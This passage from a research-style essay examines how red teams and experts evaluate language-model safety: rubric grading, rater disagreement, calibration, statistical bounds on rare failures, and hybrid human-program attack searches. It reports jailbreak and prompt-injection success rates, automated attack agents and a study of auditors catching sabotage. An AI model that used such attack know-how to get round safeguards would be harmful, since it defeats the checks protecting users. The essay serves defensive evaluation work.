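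The best evidence on whether a rubric can replace a specialist comes from medicine. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, deciding in advance what matters and how much. Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, a grader marks it as met or not met, and the points are then added up (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied this method to 3,474 of the medical summaries that Google's AI shows above search results. GPT-4.1 checked 41,180 criteria, each in a separate request. To validate the grader, the researchers compared its grades with physicians' grades on a sample of 3,000 HealthBench responses and found a macro-F1 of 0.71.

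F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader cannot score well by always giving the more common answer. In the full set of physicians' grades, 77 per cent were "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians that often but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

By a rough estimate, GPT-4.1's score of 0.71 means that it agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed the judgements of 186 physicians who applied 34 shared criteria to these responses, usually two physicians to a case. They disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. If both physicians in each pair answer "met" 77 per cent of the time, their kappa is about 0.36 and their macro-F1 against each other is about 0.68.

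*ClinConsensus* (2026) found a somewhat closer match between a GPT-5.1 grader and doctors in Chinese medicine, with an average macro-F1 of 0.76. The grader agreed more with a group of mainly junior doctors (0.78) than with a more senior group (0.74). The gap is small, but it would be worth checking whether senior doctors notice things that the model and junior doctors miss.

These studies suggest that a model can do most of the work of applying a medical rubric. They don't show that the rubric contains everything a doctor would notice, because the doctors marked the same listed criteria. A doctor who spots a dangerous drug combination that no criterion mentions has nowhere to record it. Rubrics also take a lot of expert work to write. *Does the Citation Matter?* used about 35,000 criteria that were each specific to one conversation, or roughly ten for each summary. An expert therefore has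 to read the first examples of an unfamiliar harm before a model can grade the rest.

### Errors and differences of values

Two graders may disagree because one missed something, as Gao's annotators did. Showing that grader the harmful passage should resolve the disagreement. Graders may also agree on every fact but disagree about what a good answer is, in which case more careful reading will not help.

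In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then independently rated 360 responses to invented mental-health messages. They used detailed five-point scales for eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of possible harm.

The researchers measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores due to real differences between the responses rather than differences between raters or random error. By convention, values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement. The eight scales had values from 0.09 to 0.30, and the pooled value was 0.27.

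The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about responses on suicide, where scores differed from their average by 0.60 points, than about those on attention-deficit disorder, where they differed by 0.46. They disagreed as much about responses that might reinforce hallucinations as about those on suicide. Using separate scales did not always help. Ratings for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists were probably giving much the same overall impression twice.

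Agreement was lowest on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2 on this scale, while another gave scores from 3 to 5. Both had read the responses correctly but applied different standards. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

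Jafari and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha for this scale, which is

α = 1 − Do / De,

where Do is the disagreement between scores for the same response and De is the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled. It was −0.20, and the researchers conclude that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. A steady difference in strictness is enough to explain it. Two scores for the same response always come from different people, whereas two scores drawn from the whole pool sometimes come from the same person and so tend to be closer. Alpha can therefore be negative even if the psychiatrists would rank the responses in the same order.

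Adding raters makes the average more stable. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If one psychiatrist's ratings have a reliability (r) of 0.27, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.53, and it takes nine to pass 0.75, the usual mark for "excellent". But if psychiatrists apply incompatible standards, even a stable average may reflect a standard that none of them holds. For example, if one requires an explicit reminder and another does not, the developer can't tell from a middling score whether the reminder was there or whether it should have been.

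It would be more useful to separate the factual question from the policy question. A model or even a simple program could check whether a response states that it comes from an AI, but the developer has to decide, and defend, whether every response needs such a statement. Some disagreements will be harder to separate this way, for example over how direct a response to a suicidal user should be. In those cases the developer can keep each expert's verdict and reasons, so that whoever sets the policy can see what the experts disagreed about.

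## How well experts know their own accuracy

When experts disagree about an output, or about whether a model is ready for release, a developer has good reason to side with the most confident one only if more confident experts are right more often.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated confidence matches how often the expert is right. An expert who judges 100 systems, each with 90 per cent confidence, and is right about roughly 90 of them is well calibrated at that level of confidence. The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower scores are better.

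Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure that each of ten systems will withstand a week of attacks, and five fail. The score is

[5 × (0.9 − 1)² + 5 × (0.9 − 0)²] / 10 = (0.05 + 4.05) / 10 = 0.41.

Someone who knew nothing about the systems and said 50 per cent each time would have scored 0.25.

Ten forecasts can be enough to show overconfidence this large. If each system really had an independent 90 per cent chance of withstanding attack, five or more would fail in only about one in 600 such sets. But if the same new attack broke all five systems that failed, the failures were not independent, and the expert's error was closer to one mistake than five.

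An expert can be well calibrated without being useful. The expert who said 50 per cent about all ten systems was perfectly calibrated but did not help the developer choose which to release. Another expert might give 80 per cent to five systems, four of which hold, and 20 per cent to the other five, one of which holds. This expert is just as well calibrated and scores 0.16.

### Confidence without accuracy

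Learning more about a case often makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had people read a case study in four parts, answer questions about it and estimate how accurate their answers were. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, their confidence rose as they read more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90 per cent were overconfident. A tester who has read hundreds of a model's replies may likewise feel much surer of its safety than one who has read 20, without being better at predicting where it will fail.

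Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, not on how good it is. Weak but repetitive evidence can therefore make people very sure. In red teaming, 200 failed variants of one attack could have this effect. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he could tell how each would do, even after the training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

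*Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that experts' predictions are more accurate than novices' but also more precise, so the two groups are often about equally overconfident in their precision.

Overconfidence can also lead people to ignore a better method. In three experiments by Sieck and Arkes, people used five cues to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could consult an equation that was right 77 per cent of the time, but they seldom did, and their own judgments were less accurate. In the first two experiments, neither feedback on outcomes nor feedback on calibration reduced their overconfidence. In the third, more elaborate calibration feedback reduced it, and people then relied more on the equation and made better judgments.

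Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. When they give a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn whether they were right. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites Murphy and Winkler's 1977 study of such forecasts as evidence that a great deal of practice with prompt, clear feedback can reduce overconfidence.

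### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied the skills of firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In their view, an expert's intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

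Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found cues that were not yet in the medical literature. A few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast far ahead, so more practice would not have helped.

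Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his hunches came true. Red teams can make a similar mistake. If testers expect a model to fail on political questions and mostly test those, they will probably find most of its failures there, even if the model is no weaker on politics than on other topics.

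Professionals are often skilled at only part of their work. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Red teamers probably have the same uneven skill, because some of their predictions get much better feedback than others:

| What a red teamer predicts | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|
| Whether an attack will work on a model | Usually within minutes |
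| Whether an output is harmful | Soon, but the grader may be wrong |
| How severe a failure will prove in use | After months, if ever |
| What the exercise has missed | Only if someone else finds and reports it |

An experienced tester may have good intuitions about what to try next. But they have had little chance to learn how much damage a failure does or how many failures remain, and they may feel just as sure about those questions. Kahneman and Klein stress that correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same.

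Even intuitions about attacks can become outdated. GPT-Red's fake chain-of-thought attacks usually worked on GPT-5.1 but rarely on GPT-5.6, so testers who gained their experience with the older model would have to update some of their intuitions.

### Few direct measurements

There seems to be no published study of red teamers' calibration. Such a study could ask testers to forecast the time to a first break, or an attack success rate, and compare the forecasts with the results. The nearest evidence is in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), where 39.8 per cent of researchers' predictions of experimental results were fully correct, 32.6 per cent were wrong, and the rest were partly correct. These figures measure only accuracy, because measuring calibration also requires a stated confidence for each prediction.

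Public contests give only a hint of how well experts know their own accuracy. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, about 87 per cent of submissions failed, although participants had already seen the model's replies. The participants were not necessarily overconfident, since someone who gives an attack a one in five chance of passing may still have good reason to submit it.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, though every system could still be jailbroken. Researchers could easily compare such times with testers' forecasts if the testers wrote their forecasts down beforehand, but the measured times can be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated red teamers' hours by counting the blocks of time in which each person sent at least one query. It chose the block length to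 match the hours that some of them reported in a survey, and warns that those reports may overstate the real effort.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) gives a formula that predicts jailbreak success, including that of human red teamers, from the gap between the attacker's and the target's benchmark scores. It suggests that people will become less effective once models surpass human capability. The contest by Dziemian and colleagues gives this idea limited support. More capable models tended to fail less often, but the correlation across the 13 models was only −0.31 and was not statistically significant. Within the Claude family, the more capable models failed less often, from 1.3 per cent of attempts for Haiku 4.5 to 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Developers' safety training probably explains much of the difference between families, so a forecast from capability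 alone could be badly wrong.

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against a better record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament of 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Four questions concerned AI results that later occurred, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given these results a probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups were badly surprised, but the four errors had much the same cause: AI progressed faster than people expected.

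Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. Shorter-term forecasts can also be accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research.

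Nobody can quickly check estimates of rare disasters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities. A decade without such an epidemic would have a probability of 97 per cent at the lower rate and 86 per cent at the higher one, so it would hardly show which rate was closer to the truth.

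Red teams could check their forecasts much sooner. Before each exercise, every tester could state the probability that each scenario will produce a failure within one hour and within ten hours. After 200 forecasts at 90 per cent confidence, the observed frequency would have a standard error of about two percentage points if the outcomes were independent. This would measure calibration only about whether attacks succeed, and checking forecasts of severity would require following failures after release.

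### What an unsuccessful search shows

A red team can also estimate the remaining risk statistically. If a model fails with probability p on each independent try, the chance of no failures in n tries is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n tries without a failure is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

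Some statistical methods hide the uncertainty that remains when no attack succeeds. In one such case in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, a common resampling method gave an interval from 0 to 0 per cent, because resampling results that contain no successes can never produce one. The exact upper bound was 3.6 per cent, which matches a two-sided 95 per cent interval for 100 attempts with no successes.

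The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only a share r of them, the bound rises to about 3/(rn). Qwen2.5-7B detected 17.4 per cent of harmful responses in Gao's test, so a red team that relied on it would have a bound of about 17/n.

The biggest problem is an attacker who adapts. Suppose one request in 100,000 makes a model fail every time and the rest are safe. A test of 3,000 random requests would miss the dangerous one 97 per cent of the time. After such a miss, the rule of three would correctly put the failure rate for random requests below 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who searched for the dangerous request and found it would succeed on every try. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to specify a probabilistic threat model before they use a success rate to measure safety. For the rule of three, this means stating which distribution of attacks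 the tries came from.

Continued success shows that testers have not run out of attacks that work, but it does not show how many weaknesses remain. In the Arena, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If participants had been running out of ideas, the growth should have slowed. But they could reuse one idea in many scenarios, so the count could keep rising without anyone finding a new weakness.

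It may be more useful to state the result of a failed search as a cost. If n randomly chosen attacks cost c dollars each and none works, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the share of attacks that work. Finding a working attack the same way should then cost at least nc/3 dollars on average. If the failed search cost $30,000, that average would be at least $10,000.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit. A universal jailbreak is one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. FAR.AI found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at an estimated cost of under $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more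 than $14,000.

FAR.AI calls this result "not a certificate of safety". The estimate assumes a low-effort attacker using this toolkit. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A skilled attacker might therefore pay much less than $14,000, and others could then use the same jailbreak for almost nothing.

### Forecasting rare failures

A failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen regularly in use. If a model fails once in a million requests and receives a million requests a day, it will fail once a day on average. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million tries without a failure to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

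Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a single try can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply, first with one reply generated without randomness and then with 10,000 random replies.

| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
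|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from the automated grader, whose false alarms also accumulate over 10,000 replies.

To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, drew replies from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. With k replies, the estimated failure rate is

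(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives the reply, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000.

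The method needs access to the model's weights, and an estimate for one wording may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it a better attack. For one request to Phi-4, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19 per cent. They also used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were good. But they split the requests at random, so most of the 70 per cent closely resembled requests in the 30 per cent.

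Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than in testing. They estimate each test request's probability p of producing a harmful output and fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale. On this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. With invented numbers, the forecast might look like this:

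| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

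The Brier score is of little use for judging forecasts of very small probabilities. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a forecaster who says zero scores only 0.00000001 worse on average than one who gives the true rate. Jones and colleagues therefore compare the logarithms of the forecast and the true value. But zero has no logarithm, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure that can handle estimates of zero.

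*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* forecasts the effect of more tries at the same requests. A simple forecast takes each request's success rate in 100 tries and applies the repeated-tries formula. This treats every request that survived 100 tries as perfectly safe, so the forecast is usually too low. The paper instead assumes that success rates across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If a share S of requests has broken after n tries, the forecast for N tries is

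1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α,

where α describes how thinly the curve is spread near zero. If 60 per cent of requests have broken after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 80 per cent.

This method's forecasts for 1,000 tries were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attacker, target and grader, while the simple forecast was off by an average of 12.04. The method's largest error was about six points. The test used only 159 requests and extrapolated only tenfold.

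The method did worse in *Depth, Not Breadth*, which applied a modified version to attacks that broke some requests on nearly every try and others only rarely. A single beta distribution could not fit both groups. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success over repeated tries does not follow a fixed power law, and that its fits at large numbers of tries depended on the few hardest of its 400 requests. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier estimates of rare failures have no guarantee of accuracy, and proposes formal bounds instead.

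Jones and colleagues assume that requests after release will resemble those in the test, and they studied only attackers who do not adapt. If an attacker learns from earlier results, as the one Wallace and colleagues tested did, a forecast fitted to independent attempts would underestimate that attacker more and more as the attack went on.

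## Designs that combine people and programs

Many organisations that use a formula also let an expert change its answer, so the outcome depends on whether the expert can tell when the formula is wrong. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied the records of 40,539 offenders whom a tool had sorted into risk levels. Assessors could move anyone to a different level. They did so in 15.4 per cent of cases, and 94.1 per cent of the changes raised the level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the tool's own results.

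Assessors may overestimate risk because they are blamed more for a crime by someone they rated low-risk than for needless caution. Closer supervision of the offenders whose ratings they raised may also have prevented some crimes, as precautions do on psychiatric wards. But these overrides could count as a success only if that effect explained the whole loss of accuracy.

An expert's opinion seems to help more as an extra input to the formula. Chevalier (2017) reviewed risk tools that record the assessor's overall rating as well as a total score. Scores and ratings predicted about equally well, differing significantly in only eight of 69 samples. But the rating added information to the score. Among offenders with the same score, a higher rating multiplied the odds of the predicted outcome by 1.96. If the score alone implied a risk of 40 per cent, a higher rating would raise it to 57 per cent,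 and a risk of 5 per cent would become 9 per cent.

When an expert's rating is an input to the formula, it changes the prediction only as much as past cases justify, whereas an expert who overrides the formula discards its prediction. A red team could likewise include an expert's overall impression in a fixed grading rule, alongside specific criteria like those physicians wrote for HealthBench.

### Experiments on people working with AI

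*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

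The combinations did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than either people or programs alone, whichever was better. The table gives the average g for the second comparison, so a negative number means the combination did worse.

| Experiments included | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 |
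| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 |
| People alone better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone better than people alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. The comparison is slightly biased against combinations, because the better of two measured scores is often the one that benefited more from chance.

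One team compared people, an AI, and people who saw the AI's answers on several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answers 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, so most of this evidence concerns people who could overrule a program.

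Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the effect could be positive or negative.

The newest synthesis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, finding 1,955 results in 420 papers by late October 2026. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

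Combinations did better in this collection when people and AI divided the work. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of this, and the new one tested many features of the experiments, so the result could be a coincidence. The researchers call it exploratory. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review.

Red teams can avoid much of this loss when they search for attacks, because they can keep whatever either people or programs find. Using both can still waste money, but it reduces what the team finds only if ideas from one narrow the other's search. Grading carries a greater risk of loss because the team has to combine two judgments into a single answer.

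### People choose the harms and programs search

A hybrid design divides the steps between people and a program in advance. In the simplest version, people write the goals and a program looks for ways to achieve them, as when OpenAI gave GPT-Red three objectives for its office vending machine. People can also guide GPT-Red's search. Wallace and colleagues report that it responds well to a few examples or general advice about strategy, but they give no measurements.

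*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a product from Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible. An operator types a goal in ordinary language. An agent then chooses among more than 45 types of attack, writes and runs the code, scores the replies and drafts a report. The operator can read the results and ask for a different approach without starting again.

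In the paper's case study, an operator gave the agent 68 goals and had it attack Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025. The agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 tries in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. Dheekonda and colleagues say this work used to take weeks, but they do not time anyone doing it by hand. They also acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

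The reported attack success rate of 85 per cent is probably too high. The paper counts 401 attacks (59.5 per cent) that produced a full jailbreak, 20 that produced partial compliance and 253 that ended in refusal. Dividing its 573 "findings" by the 674 attacks gives 85 per cent. If the researchers calculated the rate this way, at least 152 of the findings were refusals, which is also the number of findings with a low severity score. The same language model wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so even the 59.5 per cent figure needs an independent check.

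People can also specify who the attacker is. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite test prompts as a particular person might, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. In automated tests, a larger share of attacks succeeded and the attacks were no less varied, though the gain depended on the persona and the method. Eleven practitioners who then wrote their own personas found the results useful and said that the program suggested directions they would not have thought of. They were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they wrote a persona in the first person, so the wording of a form could affect which harms a team explores. The practitioners' opinions do not show how many more failures the tool helped them find.

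Whoever writes the goals also limits what the program can find. Feffer and colleagues note that instructions for human testers tend to concern a specific field, while those for programs usually describe harm in general terms. A team that switches from human testers to programs may therefore need to spend more time on its instructions.

### People find a failure and programs vary it

OpenAI used testers' discoveries to build an automated test while preparing its image generator DALL·E 3. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers with open-ended instructions found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. GPT-4 then wrote many more requests based on the testers' prompts, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request before producing an image. OpenAI could rerun the test on later versions with little effort. The discovery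 that GPT-4o sometimes imitated users' voices likewise led to an automated test for departures from the approved voice. Ahmad and colleagues do not report how many further failures these tests found.

Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, measured what such variation adds. They took 1,000 innocent-looking prompts that people had written to make image generators produce harmful pictures, with 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They identified seven strategies in the writers' notes. For each combination of prompt and strategy, four language models wrote 20 variations, and a program kept the four that differed most. This produced 27,650 new prompts in about 12 hours of computing, whereas the contest that supplied the originals had taken months.

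The researchers ran the new prompts on five image generators and checked the images with three automated classifiers. The table shows the share of images that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Original prompts | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity detector | 41% | 31% |
| Filter for sexual concepts | 15% | 36% |
| General detector of inappropriate images | 18% | 12% |

A lower rate can still mean many more failures, because the variations produced about 138,000 images. But two of the three classifiers look for sexual content, and half of the original prompts concerned bias or hate. The nudity detector flagged 31 per cent of the images in both of those categories, close to the 36 per cent it flagged in the sexual category. These figures are therefore little evidence of whether the variations revealed more bias.

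The variations mentioned 535 places, compared with 58 in the original prompts. Some of this increase was inevitable, because there were 28 times as many prompts and one of the seven strategies was to change the location. Quaye and colleagues warn that variations can repeat the biases of the original set. A program can vary a known failure to show how far it extends, but people still have to find other kinds of failure.

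### Programs search and people judge doubtful results

Programs produce far more results than people can read, so a team might have people confirm only what a program flags. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a version of this with 71 students, most of them new to red teaming. Each student looked for failures in a shopping assistant for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with a program's help, in varying order. The program suggested messages to send, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, but the students made the final decisions.

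Help raised the students' average success rate per attempt from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. They also tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5, but covered about the same number of kinds of failure. Nearly half of the students had no success in either session.

The study had no condition in which the program worked alone, so it cannot show whether the students added anything. In the assisted session, messages the program suggested succeeded 19.1 per cent of the time, compared with 12.9 per cent for those the students wrote themselves. That difference could be due to chance, but it leaves open the possibility that the program would have done as well without the students.

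The students were a weak check on the program's judgments. The program flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, though only 51 attempts succeeded by the study's measure. The students entered the same type of failure as the program in 264 of the 275 cases, so they accepted its classification for at least 213 attempts that the study did not count as successes. They also submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unchanged. Experts might have been more critical, but human review adds little when the reviewer approves nearly everything.

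A team can make better use of reviewers by sending them mainly doubtful results and hiding the program's verdict until they have given their own. A result is doubtful if two automated graders disagree or its score is close to the pass mark. The team also needs to check a random sample of the rest, because graders can agree and still be wrong. Suppose two graders disagree on 800 of 10,000 outputs. People judge all 800, plus 200 drawn at random from the other 9,200. If they find no errors in the sample, the team can use the rule of three to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate among the 9,200 is below 1.5 per cent, which still allows up to about 138 errors.

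### People take over where programs stall

People can also work only on the scenarios that programs have failed to break. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives a rationale for this design when it asserts that people beat automated methods on systems too complex for current programs. Its competition provides some support, because the search program failed in about nine of the 29 shared scenarios and at least one person succeeded in each of those nine. But people attacked all 29 without knowing where the program had failed, so the competition did not measure what this design would gain or how many hours it would take.

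A stall may simply mean that the program is weak, as when GPT-5.5 got stuck on data-theft tasks that GPT-Red later solved. So a team should try a restart or a stronger program before it pays an expert.

The design also needs a rule for deciding when a search has stalled. The team could hand over a scenario after 300 failures in a row, or earlier if the program's graded score has stopped rising. By the rule of three, 300 straight failures suggest a success rate below 1 per cent per query.

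At the $139 an hour that experts cost in *Render Before Reading*, three hours on each of the nine scenarios that the program failed to break would cost about $3,750, compared with $12,100 for all 29. But the team would miss whatever else people might have noticed in the other 20. It also could not judge its experts by their success rate, because they would see only the hardest cases. Crucible's 63.1 per cent success rate for mixed work has a similar flaw, since users may have turned to a program when they were stuck.

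### Measuring whether two methods complement each other

Suppose people find 40 failures in a system, a program finds 60, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 60 − 20 = 80. The overlap also gives an estimate of how many failures exist. The program found 20 of the people's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the failures there are, its 60 must be half of 120:

(40 × 60) / 20 = 120.

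About 40 failures would then remain unknown. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 90 to 146 failures.

The estimate assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Red teams will usually violate this assumption, because some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a system really has 200 failures, 100 easy and 100 hard:

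| | Easy failures | Hard failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by people | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Found by the program | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Expected on both lists | 19.4 | 0.2 | about 20 |

The formula again gives about 120, although the true number is 200. Nearly all the overlap consists of easy failures, so the program seems to have found half of the failures when it has found less than a third.

The estimate leaves out failures that neither side can find. If people and programs work from the same instructions, draw on the same published attacks and rely on the same grader, they will probably miss many of the same failures, and the estimate is then best read as a rough minimum. Letting the two sides exchange ideas lowers the estimate further, because more failures end up on both lists.

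If people instead deliberately avoid what the program has covered, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. If they work only where the program has failed, there is no overlap and the formula divides by zero.

The result also depends on what counts as the same failure. In the study by Park and colleagues, students covered all eight listed types of failure both with and without help. Applied to types, the formula gives 8 × 8 / 8 = 8, so no type seems to be missing. But because the list was closed, the estimate could never rise above eight, whatever else was wrong with the shopping assistant.

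To decide whether people are worth their cost, a team should compare the failures they find with those that more runs of the program would find for the same money. In the example, people found 20 failures that the program had missed. If another run would have added only ten, hiring people was the better use of the money, provided the failures were equally serious. If it would have added 30, the team could have done without people, unless they found different kinds of failures.

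### Assigning expert hours and limiting overrides

Ahmad and colleagues expect better automation to free experts for the most valuable work and reduce the time they spend reading unpleasant material. They give no figures, but a team can estimate the value of an expert's hour from its own records. Suppose an expert judges 12 outputs an hour and changes 30 in 100 grades where automated graders disagree, but only one in 100 where they agree. An hour on the disputed outputs corrects 3.6 grades, and an hour on the others corrects 0.12. Random checks of the outputs where graders agree are still worth doing because they test whether the one-in-100 rate is accurate.

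Choosing goals should come before either kind of grading, because careful grading cannot make up for leaving a harm off the list. At this stage, OpenAI asks outside experts to expand its first list of priorities.

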